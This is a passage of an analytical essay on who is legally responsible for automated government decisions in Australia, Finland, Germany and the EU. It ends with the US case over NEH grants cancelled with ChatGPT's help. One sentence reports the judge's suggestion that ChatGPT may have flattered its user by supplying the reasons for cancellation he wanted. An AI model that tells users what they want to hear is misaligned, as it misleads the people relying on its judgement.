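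The more recent aged care legislation therefore gives the responsible official more to do. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Automating administrative processes* says that an official called the System Governor is responsible for what automated programs do under the Act. The System Governor must take reasonable steps to ensure that the programs do only what the Act allows, and can override their wrong decisions. The department must also publish information about its automation. In the pension example, someone with these duties would at least have been expected to test the 60-cent rate before using it.

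### Advice for drafters

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, advises departments that want a clause like this. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated November 2025) says that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. The note also uses "automated decision making" for systems that only recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data, but it doesn't say that these need express authority. A department without a statutory clause therefore has an incentive to describe its system as only making recommendations, even if its officers almost always follow them.

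The note also requires legislation to name someone, by position or title, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the decision. The usual method is a deeming clause that names the minister or the head of the agency. According to the note, this must be a natural person, yet its list of usual choices includes an agency with its own legal personality. Naming an agency may work just as well for a claimant who wants to know whom to sue, but it is less suitable if the purpose is to make a human being account for what the system did.

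Several people may share the responsibility. A minister might arrange for a system's use while the head of the department controls it, as section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* also allows. Whoever makes the arrangement would usually have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the system makes only decisions a human official could validly make. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it also gives each person someone else to blame.

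Under the November note, the person who arranges for a system's use should be able to replace its decision with their own if it is not the "correct or preferable one". This generous standard means an official could change a lawful answer because a different one would be better. Departments were also to consider whether the official should have a duty to look at a decision when someone asks. Without that duty, officials might never use their power to correct mistakes.

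On discretion, the note said that the risks of automation generally grow with the amount of human thought a decision needs. Examples included deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or should get a licence. Departments had to consult the Attorney-General's Department and seek legal advice on whether a computer could lawfully or appropriately make such a decision.

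For departments that went ahead, the note suggested listing the circumstances in which an official would always, or never, reach a particular conclusion. A program can apply such a list, but the note also warned that Senate committees look for systems that apply fixed criteria where officials are supposed to consider each case on its merits. A list will be safe if it covers only cases that no sensible official could decide differently, but the longer it gets, the more it replaces the discretion it was meant to help a computer exercise.

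The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), updated in March, is shorter. It keeps the need for express authority, the named person and the warning about Senate committees, and tells departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. It no longer says that someone should be able to substitute a decision, although a later paragraph still assumes that bills will include such a power. It also omits the suggestion about listing clear cases and the advice to tell people when a system has decided their case, to publish details of the system and its quality checks, and to let only senior officials arrange for its use.

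The Office may not have changed its mind about any of this. In the March note, it still expects transparency requirements and safeguards, and it refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones. But anyone could compare a new bill with the November list, while a member of parliament who has only the March note can't tell which safeguards the bill should include.

### An override that assessors didn't have

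Australia's aged care system shows why it matters who can correct a decision. In November 2025 the government made its Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool uses it to assign the person a funding classification. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received a lower classification, and that their assessors could not override it. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints.

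The department's guide lets the System Governor and senior delegates override automated decisions. The assessors had met the applicants and could see when a result made no sense, but they had to leave it in place. A request for review can correct a mistake later, but until then a frail person has to manage with less care.

A group of senators got a bill through the upper house to make the tool support the assessors' judgement, not replace it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says the government eventually gave way, but on her page about the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* she complains that the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The November drafting note described a much broader power. An assessor may have good reasons to think that a woman with worsening arthritis belongs one level higher without being able to show that the tool's answer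 is clearly wrong.

The dispute over the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, concerns the mental process of making a decision. A 2026 bill to change the scheme permitted automated administrative decisions, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). iTnews reported in July that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations". According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, this term covered exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

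A clause like that would satisfy the majority's test in Pintarich's case by legal fiction. Parliament can do this, and the law already attributes intentions to companies. But when a court reviews a discretionary decision, it often asks what the official considered and why. If the only state of mind is one the statute attributes to a program, the court will have to examine the program, which a claimant may find much harder to challenge. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and needed much better safeguards.

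The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. In August, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) set out further changes, and later that month the NDIS (2026) announced that Parliament had passed the new laws.

### The reforms of 2026

In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The federal government accepted both recommendations. In April 2026 it told a Senate committee that the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework, which would cover AI as well as older kinds of software (Australian Government, 2026).

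On 20 July the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* assigned the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, to lead this work. Her department had been doing it since at least the previous November, when the drafting note described the plan. One statute would contain standard provisions, which would cover a particular scheme only if its own legislation brought them into effect. Parliament would not have to write new safeguards for each scheme. No framework bill appears to have followed by early December 2026.

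A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will start requiring the organisations it covers to say in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. Few agencies do this voluntarily. In January the federal information commissioner's office published a study of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. Even under the new requirement, a claimant won't be able to learn from a general statement in a privacy policy whether a computer decided her case. The government is still considering a right to ask how an automated decision was made.

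Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September, based on her policy paper *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026). It would require agencies to be open about where they automate decisions and to have human oversight and an override for high-risk ones. It would also give people the right to a quick review, and the Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. The bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a computer-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would not itself authorise any system, so each agency would still need a clause in its own legislation.

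The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that Chaney, introducing the bill, told Parliament the government had accepted the royal commission's recommendations but not carried them out. In late November, OPAX listed no progress on her bill since the day she introduced it. Four of the five other bills it lists under her name have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

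## Finland and Germany: who answers when no official decides

In 2019 the Finnish government proposed something like an Australian deeming clause for automated immigration decisions, and a parliamentary committee called it artificial. Finland's constitution holds officials personally responsible for what they do in office, and the committee could not see what anyone would be responsible for when no official had made the decision. German law restricts automation for a different reason: some decisions call for judgement.

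### Officials who answer in person

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. A member of a board who supports a decision is also responsible for it. In some cases an official called a presenter prepares the case and proposes the outcome, and is responsible for the resulting decision unless he or she has recorded a dissent. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act or neglect may demand the official's punishment. They may also claim damages from the official or the public body, within limits set by other laws.

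In wartime Britain, Herbert Morrison could keep his official's name from the Commons because he took responsibility as minister. Section 118, by contrast, lets the injured person pursue the official directly. The rule about presenters also makes people answerable for decisions they influence but don't make. If an official signs whatever a program proposes, the program does much of a presenter's work, but it can't record a dissent or be punished.

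In 2018 the government proposed letting the Finnish Immigration Service decide cases without human involvement, unless the nature of the case, a child's interests or some other special reason required otherwise. It argued that software would reduce human error and could not misuse discretion, because it could not skip a relevant provision. On section 118, it said that the experts who wrote the software's rules and could change them were officials with official liability.

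The parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, Perustuslakivaliokunta, found this indirect liability insufficient. Its opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp*, dates from February 2019 despite its number. The committee did not explain why at length, but suppose, for example, that a residence permit lapses after two years abroad, and the system counts a woman as absent because a border record shows her leaving but not coming back. The expert wrote the two-year rule correctly. If only the rule-writers answer, the woman has lost her permit even though no official has done anything wrong.

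That bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. The next one made the agency's director general responsible for the automated procedure and every decision it produced. The government pointed out that the director general ran the agency and could take over any of its cases. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), the committee called the arrangement nominal and artificial. It was unclear which official acts the director general would answer for, or whether a court could ever hold the director general liable when nobody directly controlled the individual decisions. The clause also implied that no one else could be liable, which contradicted section 118. The committee wanted the government to drop the clause and prepare general legislation for the whole administration.

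This criticism does not apply to all deeming clauses. A statute can attribute a decision to an official without assuming that the official did anything. But criminal liability and liability for negligence depend on what someone did or failed to do, so Parliament can't make an official careless merely by attributing a decision to them.

Six days after the committee's second opinion, Maija Sakslin, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, ruled on a system already in use at the Finnish Tax Administration. *Automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvät yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeet* (2020), a Ministry of Justice study, summarises the decision. The tax office's internal rules put a "process owner" in charge of matters such as nationwide working methods, planning and monitoring. Sakslin thought this too general to show what the process owner was liable for, and she did not accept that holding the post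 was enough. She concluded that the procedure was unlawful because no sufficiently precise legislation supported it. She also criticised the office for directing people with questions to a general service number, when Finnish decisions normally name someone who can explain them. In a 2022 statement from the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office, she called it regrettable that the tax office had automated so widely without a proper legal review.

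The Ombudsman can criticise a decision but can't overturn it, so her ruling did not cancel anyone's tax bill. Taxpayers who disputed the amount still had to ask for reconsideration or appeal. The tax decisions therefore kept their legal force even though, by the standard of Finland's constitution, nobody was properly answering for them.

### Nineteen million decisions a year

The ministry's study looked for officials who had actually taken part in creating or running an automated system. It divided the system's life into nine stages, from inviting bids to monitoring the finished product, and listed who might act at each. Senior officials order the system and approve its introduction, specialists write the decision rules, another official approves the rules, and someone watches for errors. An official who carelessly approved rules that left out an exception could be liable if approving them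 was part of the job.

Professor Veli-Pekka Viljanen, one of the experts who advised the committee, suggested going further by assigning each type of case to particular officials, who would supervise the system and ultimately make sure that individual decisions were lawful. This would be difficult at Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, which was making 19 million decisions a year. An official responsible for one million of them, spending a minute on each, would need almost ten years of full-time work to check one year's decisions. The study recognised that someone who had no realistic chance of checking a decision might not be negligent in missing the error.

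Compensation is less of a problem. A Finnish public body can be liable for a faulty decision even if nobody can identify the official at fault. An official's own liability is secondary, and officials don't have to pay damages for slight negligence. So the woman who lost her permit could claim compensation from the state without finding out who should have noticed the gap in the border record.

This matters for premise 4 of the argument for derived authority, which concerns the institution's duty to answer. A public body can explain a decision, correct it and pay compensation for it without any official being personally at fault. Personal liability is a useful safeguard because it gives particular people a reason to test the software and to object when a colleague wants to introduce it too soon. But it's hard to see why a tax demand should bind only if some individual could be taken to court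 for getting it wrong.

### What Finland allowed in 2023

The committee gave its opinion on a general bill on 20 January 2023 (Hirvonen, 2023, a presentation on the reform). Parliament approved the bill on 23 February, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma. One of the resulting Acts, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act from 1 May 2023.

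Section 53 e in that chapter lets an authority decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. An example from prison law in the ministry's study shows how this could work. When a prisoner comes back late from leave, the missing days don't count towards the sentence unless he had a compelling reason. A program can count days, but it can't easily apply a phrase like "compelling reason". If an official considers the prisoner's excuse and records a yes or no, the program can do the rest.

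Before the system goes into use, the authority must make a deployment decision. Under section 28 d of the Information Management Act, the decision must give reasons, list the documents behind it and state who made it. If the authority later changes the system in a way that puts the original conditions in doubt, it must decide again. Section 28 e requires it to publish the current decision on its website. These provisions come from the companion Act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023). A draft presented in Oikarinen's *Ehdotuksen vaikutukset* (2022) also required the authority to document how it had divided these duties among the people responsible for them. According to a summary of the Finnish Government's proposal, the rules on documentation, quality control and deployment were meant to help allocate official liability.

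However, no official is named as responsible for the individual decision. The authority must tell the recipient in the letter that it decided the case automatically and where to find the deployment decision. But section 53 g removes the usual requirement to name a person who can give more information, which makes lawful much of what Sakslin had criticised at the tax office.

Like the indirect liability that the committee rejected in February 2019, the reform relies on the people who prepare the system. Siivonen explains in a master's thesis that there was little alternative, because officials can't influence individual automated decisions and so can't be liable for whether each one is lawful, yet the constitution's rules on liability must still have some effect. Unlike the rejected approach, the reform requires someone to perform an identifiable official act, with written reasons, before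 the system can decide anything. An official can be blamed for writing that staff tested the border records when they hadn't, but there may be nobody to blame if staff tested carefully and one faulty record got through.

A person who receives an unfavourable automated decision must be able to ask for reconsideration, free of charge and on every point. The request goes to the authority that made the decision, or to one that shares responsibility for the same data, and that authority can't handle it automatically. The woman with the lapsed permit could therefore show her travel documents to a human official without first going to court. This requirement doesn't cover decisions that grant what someone asked for and affect no one else. That exception is sensible as long as the person got everything they asked for. The ministry had warned in its study that an apparently favourable decision may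 grant only part of a request or attach conditions to it.

Systems already in use had 18 months, until the end of October 2024, to comply. The government also proposed special rules for tax and customs. Its bill on tax procedure would have let the Tax Administration decide some requests for reconsideration automatically, weakening the guarantee in the area where Sakslin had found the problem.

### Germany and decisions that need judgement

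German administrative law starts from the administrative act, an authority's binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or an order to pay a fee. In 2016, the German parliament added section 35a to the Administrative Procedure Act, effective January 2017. The section allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permitted it and the decision involved neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

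An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. If a law says that a town "may" let a café put tables on the pavement, the town has to choose whether to allow them. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it some room, which courts will respect, to judge whether a condition is met. Examiners have this room when they judge how good a candidate's answer is. If a law says that every registered resident shall receive a parking permit for €30, the office has nothing to choose or judge, and a program can issue the permits.

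The usual reasoning is close to the British rule on discretionary powers. A town that may allow café tables has to consider the particular café and street, whereas the legislature has already made the decision for the parking permit. Requiring a legal provision adds a further check, since an authority can't decide for itself that its work is routine enough to automate.

Section 35a also removed any doubt that a fully automated permit counts as an administrative act, even though no official reaches a conclusion about the case. Joseph Pintarich lost in court in Australia because of a similar doubt. Section 35a doesn't specify which official answers for the permit. A German authority may leave a name and signature off an act it produces automatically, but the document must still identify the authority.

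People can also get an official's attention by supplying relevant facts the program would miss, which section 24 requires an authority using automation to take into account. Tax offices work under a separate code with a similar rule. If a taxpayer explains something unusual in a designated field of the return, an official has to look at it. In tax and social security, the main test for automation is whether there is a reason for an official to handle the case, so the ban in section 35a doesn't govern every automated decision in Germany.

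In German law, an unlawful administrative act normally remains effective until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it, unless the defect is serious and obvious enough to make it void. Suppose the town's computer orders a café owner to remove her tables, in a matter that section 35a reserves for an official. If she ignores the order and misses the deadline for challenging it, she may have to comply. The town was not entitled to use the computer for this decision, so premise 2 fails, but the order may still bind her legally. Gerry Adams's detention order, by contrast, never had legal force, and he did not have to challenge it before escaping.

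### Whose decision is a credit score?

Both countries' rules operate alongside Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception allows such decisions where national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The bill that the Finnish committee considered in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp* was meant to provide that authorisation.

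Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, and it isn't always obvious who has made one. A German woman failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender an unfavourable assessment of her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose how it weighted the information about her. It also said it only supplied information, and its customers decided whom to lend to.

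The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this division of responsibility in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had produced it.

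The ruling makes the body that can explain the result responsible for it. But SCHUFA still had no power to grant or refuse the loan, and its score required nothing of the woman, so she had no duty to obey either the agency or the lender. The agency is in the same position as the ladder company.

Public authorities should still take notice. Section 35a covers only fully automated acts, and the Finnish chapter applies only when no human checks and approves the result. An office could try to avoid both by having an official approve whatever a supplier's system recommends. After SCHUFA, that may not avoid Article 22, because the recommendation itself can count as the decision if the official relies on it strongly enough. The court did not set a figure for how strong the reliance must be, and a national court would have to examine how the official actually worked. (Whether people who oversee such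 systems correct them in practice is a separate question, taken up with the studies of human oversight.)

### Would a responsible official be enough?

Finland's dispute began with who answers for a decision, while Germany's section 35a concerns the kind of decision. In practice the two countries are closer than this difference suggests, because Finland's Constitutional Law Committee also said that automation does not suit decisions involving wide discretion, and section 53 e leaves individual consideration to people. The Finnish rule is more flexible than the German one, because an official can deal with the one question that needs judgement and leave the rest to a program.

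Suppose a German town automates its decisions on café tables and offers a Finnish-style remedy. It names an official who has tested the system, will answer for every refusal and will reconsider any case on request. The system refuses 300 applications because the pavements are less than two metres wide. One of the cafés is at the end of a dead-end lane where hardly anyone walks. Its owner can ask for reconsideration, and the official may well let her have the tables. But the town was supposed to consider her situation before refusing, and it did so only after she complained. An owner in the same position who assumed the computer must be right, and so didn't complain, would never get the judgement the law requires.

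An official's accountability therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because accountability mostly operates after a decision, while discretion has to be exercised in making it. The official can solve it by doing some of the deciding, either by looking at the doubtful applications first or by thinking carefully about narrow pavements in advance and listing the exceptions. The second method has the same weakness as the lists in the Australian guidance on discretion, and it also leaves out whatever nobody thought of.

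A defender of automation could answer that busy officials also often apply a two-metre rule without thinking about dead-end lanes. They probably do, and a court might find their decisions unlawful for the same reason. Their practice doesn't show that the legislature intended nobody to think about such lanes. If the legislature did want a computer to choose, it could pass a law saying so, which would satisfy premise 2. The café owner could still object that she had to accept one of several lawful outcomes even though nobody could tell her why the town preferred it.

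### Rules that nobody wrote

Finnish law treats a fixed program and a learned model differently, even though the two may give the same answer in nearly every case. Section 53 e requires automated decisions to follow processing rules based on the applicable law and prior consideration. Hirvonen describes the reform as limited to rule-based automation. The transport agency Traficom tells the public that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

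A learning system finds regularities in past applications and their outcomes, and uses them to predict how a new application will be decided. According to the ministry's study, this is a forecast based on probabilities, not a legal assessment, so it may not meet the constitutional requirement that public power rest on law. Suppose a model trained on past benefit decisions learns that officials usually refused applicants from one postcode, perhaps because many of them had savings above the limit. It then refuses a new applicant from that postcode who has no savings. Even if 98% of the model's predictions are right, her postcode is not a legal ground for refusing her. The official who approved the system also can't point to the rule that caused the error, because nobody wrote one.

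Section 35a was not written with this distinction in mind. It bars fully automated decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment, but it doesn't expressly bar a learned model from applying a rule that leaves no choice. A model that reads handwritten forms and passes the figures to a fixed program seems harmless enough if someone checks how often it misreads them. A model that predicts whether an applicant qualifies is harder to defend, even when the law leaves no discretion, because it may be relying on facts about other people when the law makes her entitlement depend on her own circumstances.

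The Finnish study describes inspections, analysis and forecasting as more natural uses for learning systems. The city of Espoo had used one to find 280 factors in social, health and early-education data that predicted whether a child would become a client of child protection services. Such a forecast gives a social worker reason to look into a family's situation but does not oblige the family to do anything. It can still be intrusive, and under the reasoning in SCHUFA it could count as the decision itself if the social worker followed it almost automatically.

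German tax law has a similar arrangement for choosing which returns an official should examine. Tax offices may use automated risk management, but officials must check the returns it flags, be able to select others themselves, and examine a sufficient number chosen at random. The random checks are especially useful for a learned system, because officials who saw only the returns it flagged could not find the errors it had learned to miss.

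Learned systems could also help to write the fixed rules. A language model might turn a benefits statute into several hundred processing rules, each of which an official can read, test on old cases and compare with the statute. If officials make these checks and then approve the rules, their position is much like that of the Porto Alegre council, which enacted a text that ChatGPT had drafted. The deployment decision would show who had adopted the rules and why. If the officials approve the rules unread, the authority will have met the formal requirement to have rules, but without giving them the advance consideration expected under section 53 e.

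## The United States: grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the American federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. In the spring of 2025, two men from outside the agency used ChatGPT to help decide which of its grants to cancel. Nobody at the NEH first gave written reasons for doing so, as someone at a Finnish authority must before it can automate a decision. The head of the agency didn't know they had used ChatGPT, but his name was at the bottom of the notices, which ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

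Two groups of scholars and writers sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government had broken the law in three ways. Her opinion is 143 pages long, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. She gave different answers to the questions of who was responsible for the cancellations and who had the authority to make them.

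The notices ordered the scholars to do little, but they claimed to end a right to money that many had planned their lives around. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. The cancellation came on 3 April 2025, four weeks before her grant period was due to begin.

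### How the list was made

Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who normally has to wait for a recommendation from a council made up mostly of private citizens. Expert panels and staff assess the applications first. Cancellations had been very rare. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could recall only a couple, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

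In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some other causes, as far as the law allowed. In February, he ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body he had set up within the Executive Office of the President. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with the disfavoured causes as high, medium, low or not applicable.

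Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for DOGE's "Small Agencies Team". Both were in their twenties, and neither had any experience in government, running grants or judging humanities research. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

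Fox then turned to the grants that the NEH's staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted each short description from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

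ChatGPT flagged a project on ancient writings attributed to Moses as related to DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought. It also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which it described as promoting inclusivity in digitisation. Another flagged project was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes. The explanation for that decision ran well over the character limit, and it only summarised the project and added "#DEI" without giving the connection.

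McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question explains many of the answers just as well. A person asked to say in 20 words whether a book about the Uyghurs related *at all* to diversity might also say yes. The plastics answer is harder to explain this way.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet with a yes-or-no column and a "DEI Rationale" column. About 1,477 grants were marked for cancellation in the final lists. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore can't have saved many grants, and the chatbot may have done more to supply reasons for cancelling grants than to determine which were cancelled.

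### The name on the notices

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists, but nobody told him where the explanations had come from. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top" and would prefer to have him on its side, but that he should "let us know if you're no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

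The next day, McDonald asked them to spare any project whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI. He added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". They rejected his request.

DOGE staff wrote the notices, and Fox sent them from an email address outside the NEH's official system. One version gave every recipient the same reasons, including that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its own terms. McDonald presumed that someone at DOGE had typed his signature. On 3 April, Fox told him that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out. The head of the NEH's research division later wrote that "this was not an agency decision".

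McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why the lists kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. McMahon thought the evidence so one-sided that the question didn't need a trial. She found that Fox and Cavanaugh had decided which grants to cancel, and that McDonald had decided only to let them use his name, which she called "simply a fig leaf".

### Three separate defects

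The ruling on statutory authority concerns who made the cancellations. No statute gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. In another case, government lawyers had argued that DOGE didn't have to disclose its records under freedom of information law, telling the Supreme Court that Congress had not created DOGE and that its authority was "purely advisory". That description made it very hard to defend what DOGE had done at the NEH.

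Trump's orders didn't authorise DOGE to cancel the grants either, because they told agency heads to act and DOGE to advise. McMahon also held that an executive order could not have given DOGE a power that Congress had given to the chairperson. She relied on a case from the Korean War, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger national defence.

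Courts rarely accept claims of this kind. In July 2025, when the judge had much less evidence, she found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to succeed on it. The government had first produced 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After she ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more. The scholars learned how their projects got on the list only because they sued.

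The First Amendment ruling concerns the reason for the cancellations. The American government may favour its own opinions when it speaks for itself, but McMahon found that NEH grants pay for other people's speech. Recipients can copyright their work, and the grant terms make clear that their views don't necessarily represent the agency's. So the government couldn't cancel a grant over a viewpoint it disliked. ChatGPT had often misread projects, but this didn't matter because DOGE had cancelled the grants over views about DEI that it believed the projects expressed.

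The third ruling was that DOGE violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, DOGE explicitly classified projects by the race, sex, religion and other characteristics of the people they were about, and these classifications had no rational connection to a legitimate purpose. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that DOGE had "blatantly used" such characteristics. One cancelled project was about graphic narratives by Jewish women who had survived Nazi persecution. The judge thought it had apparently counted as DEI both because its subjects were Jewish and because they were women.

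Equal protection and free speech overlap in this case, but they don't have to. A rule against funding any book about women, regardless of the book's argument, would treat people differently by sex without singling out a viewpoint.

The plaintiffs in one of the two suits also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the statute that governs how agencies make decisions. That claim would have been the natural place to object that a chatbot's 20-word answer is no basis for ending a grant. McMahon left the claim undecided because the plaintiffs had already won and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it. She therefore didn't rule on whether an agency may use ChatGPT to help review grants.

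### Was it ChatGPT's doing?

The government suggested there was no real constitutional problem because ChatGPT had done any classifying by viewpoint. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that the judge rejected this argument. Her answer, which the SDNY Blog quotes, recalls a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who excused her behaviour by saying the devil had made her do it. "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT," the judge wrote, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" for the project.

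She was surely right. Fox chose the tool, wrote the question and put the answers into the list. The government could hardly have blamed an intern for answering the same question. The question was about exactly the subject that the government wanted to stop funding, so the discrimination began with the instructions.

A case would be harder if an agency gave a model a neutral task, such as ranking applications by scholarly merit, and the model marked down projects on Jewish history without anyone noticing. The ranking would still be the agency's, and the applicants would have a serious complaint. But the First Amendment ruling depended on the government's reason for cancelling the grants, and here nobody at the agency would have a discriminatory reason. Calling the model the agency's instrument would establish whose ranking it was, but not whether the agency had discriminated on purpose.

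ChatGPT also differed from a traffic signal because Fox had settled less in advance than a highway department does. He had decided what would happen to DEI projects but left the definition of a DEI project to ChatGPT. This doesn't reduce the government's responsibility, just as a man who drives blindfolded is responsible for where the car ends up. Leaving the definition to ChatGPT would matter much more if the government wanted people to accept the answers as its own considered judgement about their work.

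### Responsibility without authority

The government had to answer in court for what ChatGPT wrote as fully as if Fox had written it himself. But the cancellations had no authority, because the people directing them had none. On McMahon's reasoning, Trump could not give DOGE the chairperson's power over NEH grants, so Fox didn't have that power either, and he couldn't give it to a list by having ChatGPT help write it.

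An output can therefore be attributable to an institution without being authoritative. Similarly, when police officers break into the wrong house, the police force has to pay for the door, but the officers' mistake doesn't give them a right to be there. The cancellations stopped the scholars' money, which is a real use of power, but did not validly end anyone's grant.

American law can attribute an act to the government for one purpose and not for another. People generally can't sue the United States without its consent, with an exception for suits against officials who exceed their powers, because what those officials do is then "not the conduct of the sovereign". Yet the cancellations could violate the First Amendment only because they *were* the government's conduct. The two rules are compatible if attribution depends on its purpose. The exception stops officials from using the government's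 immunity to protect unlawful acts. Under the constitutional rule, the government still can't disown what its officials do.

The use of McDonald's name is more puzzling. Under the adoption model, a minister who signs an assistant's letter makes it her own even if she hasn't read it, though she could have sent it back. McDonald had at least seen the lists, and he let DOGE use his name, but DOGE had overruled him when he objected, and he had written that the decision was theirs. Two people at the NEH had decided to cancel the grants, though neither was entitled to. In Pintarich's case in Australia, by contrast, nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter announced.

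This part of the ruling on authority seems the most open to dispute. Officials often carry out decisions they dislike because a superior insists, and their actions normally still count as their own. If McDonald had written, "I disagree, but I am terminating these grants," it would be much harder to say that he hadn't terminated them. The government could argue that letting DOGE use his name amounted to the same thing. His email is strong evidence against that, as is the fact that DOGE wrote and sent the notices itself.

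### If the chairman had chosen

If McDonald had instead reviewed every grant with his staff, decided for himself to cancel the same 1,477, and signed the notices, nobody could say that the decision came from people with no power over NEH grants.

He might still have exceeded his powers. The statute lets the chairperson impose certain consequences on recipients who substantially fail to carry out the purposes of their grants. A regulation also lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". McMahon did not think the statute allowed anyone to cancel grants wholesale because a new administration disliked them. Congress had also told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, so a chairman who cancelled a grant because it supported such work would be working against the statute.

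The two constitutional defects would also remain. Neither Fox nor a lawfully appointed chairman may cancel a grant because of its viewpoint or because it concerns Jewish women.

A real review probably would not have produced the same list, though. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the entries, he agreed that several had nothing to do with DEI, including the medical flap books, a plan to digitise African American newspapers, and a Holocaust education programme at a Catholic university. Careful reviewers would have removed those, leaving the projects that did argue for diversity and inclusion, and cancelling those is the clearest form of viewpoint discrimination. With a more accurate classifier, some scholars would have kept their grants, but the other cancellations would still have been unlawful.

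A lawful purpose would have made more difference. McDonald could have used ChatGPT to find recipients who had not filed their required financial reports, had his staff check each case, and ended the grants of those who had broken their terms. Those terminations could well have been valid, even though a chatbot would have produced the first list.

### Grants restored, payment uncertain

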